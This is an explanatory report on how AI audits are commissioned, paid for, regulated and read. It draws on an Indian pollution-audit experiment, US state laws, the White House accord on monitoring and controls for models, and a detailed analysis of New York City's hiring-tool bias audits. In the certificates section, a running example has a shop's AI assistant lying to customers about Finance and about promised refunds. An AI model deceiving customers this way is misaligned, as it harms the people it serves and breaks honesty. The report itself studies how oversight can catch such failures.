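The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but no group received them alone. The changes probably depend on each other. An auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and plants that chose their own auditors could still look for a lenient firm even if there were rechecks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs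 of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

An organisation that commissions many AI audits could copy most of this. An online marketplace could collect a fee from each of its shops, assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them enough to cover the work, and have a second team repeat one audit in five. Rechecking is harder for AI than for waste water, because two honest teams attacking the same chatbot might get very different results. The second team should therefore focus on checks that have a definite answer, such as comparing the refunds a chatbot promised with those the shop paid. Random assignment also wastes effort if each new auditor needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. In such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest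 assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

### When a penalty deters

Even an honest audit may not change a company's behaviour if a bad result costs it little. If the company weighs only the expected costs, it has no reason to cut corners when

review probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from cutting corners

Suppose a company can save $50,000 by skipping safety tests. It has a 10% chance of facing a review, and the reviewer would detect the omission 30% of the time. The company's chance of getting caught is 3%, so the penalty must exceed $50,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.67 million, for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings.

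| Review probability | Detection rate | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | $1.67 million |
| 10% | 90% | $556,000 |
| 100% | 30% | $167,000 |
| 100% | 90% | $56,000 |

By this formula, cheap checks of every company can deter better than thorough inspections of a few. In the earlier budget example, a cheap check cost $7,500 and detected 30% of faults, while a thorough inspection cost $300,000 and detected 90%. For the price of checking every company cheaply, a regulator could thoroughly inspect only 2.5% of them. The penalty needed for deterrence would be about $2.2 million with thorough inspections, compared with $167,000 with cheap checks. This comparison leaves out the cost of confirming each alarm before punishing anyone.

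But the comparison holds only for faults that the cheap check can detect. If it can't detect a fault, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Companies that know what the check covers can cut corners elsewhere, so a regulator still needs to do some thorough inspections at random.

The formula also assumes that the company can pay. A $1.67 million fine deters a company with only $500,000 to lose no more than a $500,000 fine does. For such a company, the regulator has to review more often or detect more violations. The penalty could also be a lost contract or a delayed release, which can cost more than a fine.

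The same reasoning applies to auditors. Suppose a lenient report earns an auditor $100,000 in future profit from a grateful client. If someone rechecks 20% of her audits and would notice the leniency half the time, she has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty must cost her more than $1 million to deter her. Losing her licence might cost that much if she needs it to work, but a warning letter would not.

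### What the rules require

Current rules differ in what an auditor must examine and in how independent she must be.

| Rule | Depth | Coverage | Frequency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents | Most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Before release and after substantial changes | None |
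| EU AI Act, outside assessment | An approved body examines documents and can request further tests | Some biometric systems, and AI in certain products such as medical devices | Before release, after substantial changes and at renewal | The body must be independent, but the provider pays it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework | Large developers of frontier models | Yearly, from 2028 | No financial interest in the developer, which hires the auditor |
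| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit duty for developers in the official summaries | Auditors and verification organisations | Not applicable | Conflict-of-interest rules for registered auditors |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Six companies | Not stated | "Independent", without a definition |

A company that assesses itself under the EU AI Act may have better access than any outsider, so its examination could in principle be thorough, but nobody independent has to confirm the result before release. Even a biometric provider can often choose self-assessment if it fully follows the EU's official technical standards.

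When the Act requires an outside body, that body starts by reviewing documents and can ask for more evidence or tests. It can examine the model itself only if other reasonable checks have proved insufficient, which is close to what Cen and Alur propose.

#### Illinois

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

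The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer writes its own framework, which must address subjects listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. A company might therefore pass by following a weak framework.

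Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. How far this shift goes will depend on what auditors do. If they only compare the framework with the company's written procedures, they won't learn whether staff follow either.

According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer also has to "retain" an auditor every year, in the law's wording as DLA Piper (2026) describes it. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a forbidden financial interest, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

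Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so members of the public can't sue under it. Every large developer faces a yearly audit, so the review probability is 100%. If we assume audits detect 30% of violations, a $1 million fine would deter a company from cutting corners only if it stood to gain less than $300,000. A large developer could gain far more by releasing a model a month early, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

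#### California

Two California laws from September 2026 regulate the people who examine AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, which a state agency must set up by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules.

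A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred the auditor from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. An auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill requires the same agency to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks, with advice from working groups. Under an early version, if someone sued over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have made certificates more valuable, but also given developers more reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

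Neither law's official summary mentions a requirement for developers to have an audit. In its analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the registry as preparation in case the law later requires audits.

#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. It describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

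The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor must use, or whether anyone must publish the report. The accord also sets no penalties, so the official penalty in the deterrence formula is zero, although a company that broke its promise might lose customers or provoke stricter laws. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

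On 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates for some of these steps. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance with the accord by the same date.

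This timetable leaves little time for a thorough inspection before the board meets. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have one month, but Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level takes at least several months. She might also have to begin before the company has settled the standards for its controls. The committee could usefully review her plan in January, but it shouldn't treat an early report as evidence that the controls work.

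More federal proposals may follow. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February.

### What certificates certify

A company can also buy a certificate or an assurance report even when no law requires one. Vendors often list certificates and reports together on their websites, but the examinations behind them cover different things.

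| Certificate or report | What the examiner checks | Usual timing | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | Three-year certificate with yearly follow-up audits | That a particular AI system is safe or accurate |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | One date (Type 1) or a period of months (Type 2) | That an AI system gives correct or harmless answers |
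| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, including technical tests of the agents | Quarterly retests | That the agent is safe in situations outside the tests |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could show that someone at the refund shop is responsible for the assistant and reviews its risks, and a SOC 2 report could show that former employees lose access to customer records. The shop could hold both even if the assistant lies about Finance.

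SOC 2 concentrates on the company's controls and AIUC-1 tests the agent, so the two complement each other. Desai reports that the AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and AIUC (the company behind AIUC-1) now offer them together. She calls this a promising step but says better methods don't guarantee a credible assessment, because assessors also need expertise and independence.

Quarterly retesting only partly solves configuration drift, because the model, instructions or tools can change between tests. A buyer should therefore ask for the date of the last test and a list of changes since then.

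The buyer should also read the certificate's scope statement, because a company can seek certification for only part of its business. A vendor's valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might cover its research office but not the team that runs the product the buyer wants.

### Proposals to oversee auditors

Financial auditing offers a model for overseeing AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe how the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed auditors of public companies under a private non-profit body that decides who may audit, investigates them and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require this. The main conflict of interest remains because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

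Several auditing firms want rules for their own profession. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of audit quality, and accreditation where appropriate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. BABL AI, another auditing firm, supported California's registry, and its chief executive testified for the bill.

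These firms could profit from such rules, because compulsory audits would bring them customers and accreditation would make it harder for competitors to enter the market. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, but the problem they describe is real. In Gujarat, plants bought audits for less than the cost of taking the measurements, and the reports were often false.

Some business groups object that rules for auditors are premature. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards for judging auditors' quality, so a registry could spread questionable audits and breed distrust. This is a fair concern about the label "registered", which customers may read as a guarantee of skill. The objection is weaker against conflict-of-interest rules, because a state can forbid auditors from owning shares in the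 companies they audit without having a technical standard for chatbots.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismisses outside assessment as "pseudoscience". The criticism is much too broad, though it is partly fair when an auditor expresses high confidence without knowing how often her methods miss a fault. Comparing the promises a shop's AI assistant made with the shop's bank statements is ordinary checking, and an auditor can test her methods on planted faults and report how many she missed.

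Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers, leaving gaps in the market. A $300,000 audit would take 15% of a company's yearly revenue if it earns $2 million, but only 0.0015% if it earns $20 billion. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring audits only of large developers. A small company that sells a hiring tool may then face no outside examination, even though its tool could harm many applicants.

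Small shops that rent the same assistant could share the cost of one inspection and choose the auditor together, instead of relying on one chosen by the vendor. They have a reason to want a thorough inspection because they lose money if the auditor misses a fault. The vendor would still have to give the auditor access, which the shops could make a condition of renewing their contracts. Each shop would then need only a smaller check of its own instructions, tools and payment limits.

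## Judging finished audits: New York City's hiring law

Most of the audit rules described so far are too new to have produced any audits, but New York City has enforced its hiring law since July 2023. Employers have published enough audits under it for researchers and a state watchdog to check their quality. The law requires a short set of calculations from hiring records, so these audits show how much a reader can learn from a low-cost check.

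### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

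The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rule for applying it. Under that rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same scoring tool and have different duties. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight and the interview 30% needs an audit, but one that gives them 40% each does not, as long as the score never overrules other conclusions.

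The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. She then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The result is the group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is

40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and New York City's Local Law 144 does not adopt it. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law. Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023) reports that the city confirmed the law requires no specific action on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. New York State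 amended one of these, its human rights law, in December 2025 to explicitly recognise claims based on a practice's effects, even without intent to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 16 men and 4 women, so the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

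The required calculations also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. They don't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job or examine what recruiters do with its recommendations.

### Fifty applicants of unknown sex

The ratios leave out applicants who don't state their sex or race, but auditors report how many there were. If another 50 people of unknown sex apply in the example above, the published ratio is still 0.8.

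Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far missing data could move a ratio. Take a group with a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate R must satisfy

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ R ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For the women, a is 100, s is 40 and x is 50. The second and third rows of the table show the result, and the other rows show the results of different assumptions.

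| Assumption about the 50 | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 of 100, or 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them | 40 of 150, or 27% | 50% | 0.53 |
| All are women, and the tool selected them | 90 of 150, or 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| 25 are women, all rejected; the men's rate stays the same | 40 of 125, or 32% | 50% | 0.64 |
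| 25 are women, all selected; the men's rate stays the same | 65 of 125, or 52% | 50% | 1.04 |
| 25 are women, all rejected, and 25 are men, all selected | 40 of 125, or 32% | 75 of 125, or 60% | 0.53 |
| 25 are women, all selected, and 25 are men, all rejected | 65 of 125, or 52% | 50 of 125, or 40% | 1.3 |

The method of Gerchick and colleagues puts the women's ratio somewhere between about 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio above 1 means women are the most selected group, so an official report would give their ratio as 1 and the men's as lower.

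It is unlikely that all 50 are women. A milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of men and women as the rest, narrows the range to between 0.64 and 1.04. But this range keeps the men's rate at 50%, even though half of the unknown applicants are now assumed to be men. If those men's results can vary too, the range widens to between 0.53 and 1.3, as the last two rows show. The lowest ratio that any split of the 50 allows is 0.52, which occurs if 38 are women, all rejected, and 12 are men, all selected.

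When an applicant's sex is missing, an auditor can't guess it from a first name, because the city's guidance forbids inferred data, according to Mondaq. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the auditor at least publish the selection rate for applicants whose sex is unknown. If the tool selected 22 of the 50 (44%), close to the 45% rate for everyone else, it probably didn't penalize applicants for not disclosing their sex, but it could still have treated the men and women among the 50 differently.

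The same amount of missing data matters much more for a small group. The city's rule includes a sample audit with 250 people of unknown sex or race. By the same formula, the women's published ratio of 0.98 could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. The Native American group has only 41 applicants, and its published ratio of 0.85 could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

The rule also allows an auditor to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's sample audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit the result most likely to worry a reader. The exclusion is defensible because the tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But it would be better to publish the ratio with a warning about the small numbers.

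### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The team found 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They copied the results into a single dataset, checked the entries against the original reports, and published the data and their code.

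In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier study of 13 reports, in which 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. If an audit has 17 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 50% chance that at least one does.

All of the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. Some may be due to chance, because the groups can be small. A tool that selects half of every group in the long run still has a 13% chance of selecting fewer than 8 applicants from a group of 20. That group's ratio would then be below 0.8 when compared with a group selected at exactly 50%.

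Missing data make even the good ratios hard to trust. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the researchers calculated bounds for its ratios. If all those applicants could belong to one group, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix as the other applicants, the share was 28%. These percentages count ratios that could have been below 0.8, so they don't estimate how many tools disadvantage a group.

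Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Some audits used applicant scores generated by a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so they tend to produce similar rates for every group whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

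Real records can mislead too, because the rule lets a vendor pool data from many employers. In an invented example, ten employers use one tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 50 men and 50 women. The tenth sets a different passing score, and the tool selects 50 men and 20 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, a ratio of 0.94, and all ten employers can post that figure.

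Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data from several employers could explain this without anyone breaking a rule, but a JetBlue applicant would learn little from the company's report about how the tool treats people who apply there.

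Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. By the city's definition it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did, usually because the auditor hadn't used the most selected group as the basis for comparison. Using a different group can make a low ratio look acceptable. If a tool selects 60%, 50% and 45% of three groups, the lowest group's ratio is 0.75 against the highest group but 0.9 against the middle one.

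Despite these weaknesses, some companies drew strong conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

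Five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies track applicants with software, which often includes some automated processing.

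Wright and colleagues explain why these figures can't show that most employers are breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Or it may be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has chosen not to publish a finished audit. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

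The law may also have discouraged some employers from using these tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some had begun to avoid them even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. If so, some employers have no audit because the law led them to avoid the tools. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly people judge them instead.

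For the same reason, the published audits are not a random sample of tools in use. An employer that expects a bad ratio has an incentive to treat its tool as outside the law, because a published result could help someone sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom may partly explain why nearly all the audits they found had good ratios. The average of the published ratios therefore doesn't show how the city's hiring tools perform in general.

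### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the audit in detail. They write for DCI, a firm that sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

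The city department had reviewed 32 companies known to have published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

The difference seems to come from how many requirements each review checked and how closely. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for judging violations and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) likewise treats the gap between the two counts as a sign that the department's criteria missed some of the law's requirements. None of these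 accounts suggests that the Comptroller's staff had deeper access to the tools, so a closer reading of the same audits may have been enough to find most of the problems.

The Comptroller's staff called the 17 problems potential violations, and one company may account for several of them, so we can't conclude that the department missed 16 violations. If investigators confirmed all 17, and the department's one finding was among them, its review would have caught about 6%. Nobody has published such a confirmation, so the real rate could be much higher.

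Both reviews also measured only whether companies had followed the law, not whether their hiring tools discriminate. A company that properly calculated and published a ratio of 0.3 could pass both reviews, while a company with a fair tool could fail for posting its results late.

The companies in this comparison had at least published something. To find those that hadn't, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notice. But an applicant who received no notice may never learn that the employer used a tool in rejecting her.

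People who do complain may not get through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and operators misdirected 75% of them, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. In testimony on another bill, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said it had not received a significant number of complaints and described its approach as "education-first". With a complaint line this unreliable, the department would have received few complaints whether violations were rare or common.

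### The department's reply and enforcement in 2026

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and closer reviews of bias audits, with interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It would not study why so few people complain or set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it might look into some of them.

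These refusals matter more than one would think from the number of recommendations the department accepted. Better handling of complaints will not reveal employers that nobody complains about. By investigating the 17 potential violations, the department could have learned how often its reviews miss violations.

The department has since become much more active in other areas. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's guide from November, describes a new commissioner, a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The guide lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but describes no case under it. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and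 two other city agencies warned companies that relying on an algorithm does not excuse breaking the law. The new division has the skills to examine hiring tools if the department assigns it that work.

The penalties under Local Law 144 are small by comparison. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That might worry a small employer, but by the deterrence formula given earlier, it deters little while the chance of detection is low.

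### What the law achieved and which flaws rules could fix

Before this law, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Gerchick and colleagues learned about the audits' weaknesses entirely from documents that employers published because of the law, and other researchers can now check their dataset. Wright and colleagues also credit the law with increasing public information and creating a market for auditors. A law requiring deeper but confidential audits might have produced better evidence about each tool, but outsiders could not have judged the quality of those audits.

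Some of the law's cost-saving features are also defensible. Using one simple calculation lets readers compare tools, at least when auditors follow the definition. Pooling lets employers with few applicants share an audit, and may give more reliable results when all the employers use the tool in the same way. The independence rule is fairly strict about connections with the tool. An auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use it. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

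Better rules alone could fix many of the flaws. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard machine-readable format, and a ban on replacing old audits with new ones. They also want auditors to state the version of the tool, calculate bounds for missing data, and compare groups at the passing scores that employers actually use. None of this requires white-box access or a new method. An auditor who already has the applicants' records could calculate the bounds in minutes.

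The most serious gap, which is harder to close, is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and nobody checks. Until that changes, better rules for audits will improve only the audits that employers choose to publish. The city could require employers to register every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight they give it, and then check some of the registrations. It could go further and require employers to act on a bad ratio, but it would then have to decide which ratios are unacceptable and which justifications to accept.

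### A checklist for reading an audit report

A reader can apply the lessons from New York to an audit of any AI system. If the audit report doesn't answer one of the questions below, the reader should ask the auditor. If the auditor can't answer it either, the reader should rely only on a narrower claim that doesn't depend on the answer.

| Item | What to ask | What went wrong in New York |
|---|---|---|
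| Claim | What did the auditor test, and does the headline claim more? | A vendor claimed that no biases influenced its tool, although the law requires tests only for sex and race |
| Version | Which version, settings and passing score did the auditor test? | Without version numbers, researchers could not tell whether results changed from 2023 to 2024 because the tool had changed |
| Data | Do the data come from real use by this organisation? | Some auditors used random scores, and others pooled many employers' records |
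| Access | What could the auditor see, and what did she ask for without getting it? | Reports rarely stated the auditor's access, and some auditors told researchers that they had struggled to get data |
| Exclusions | Which groups, periods or uses did the auditor leave out? | In the city's sample audit, the 2% rule allows the auditor to omit the only ratio below 0.8 |
| Missing cases | How many cases lack data, and how far could they move the result? | Most audits lacked some applicants' race or sex but gave no bounds |
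| Payer | Who chose and paid the auditor, and has she ever reported a failure? | An auditor passed tools despite missing most of the demographic data, and researchers found no tool that it had failed |
| Date and expiry | When did the auditor collect the data, and what would make the result out of date? | Some 2024 audits seemed to reuse the previous year's data, and some companies replaced old reports at the same web address |

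For the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a summary that answers these questions might read as follows:

> We tested version 3.2 of the tool at a passing score of 70, using all of this employer's applications from January to June. Among the 200 applicants who stated their sex, the tool selected women at 0.8 times the rate of men. Another 50 did not state their sex, so the ratio for all applicants could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.3. We had the tool's results and the applicants' records but did not examine the model or the recruiters' final decisions. We did not test for bias by race, age or disability. The employer chose and paid us. This result expires after 12 months, or sooner if the employer changes the version or the passing score.
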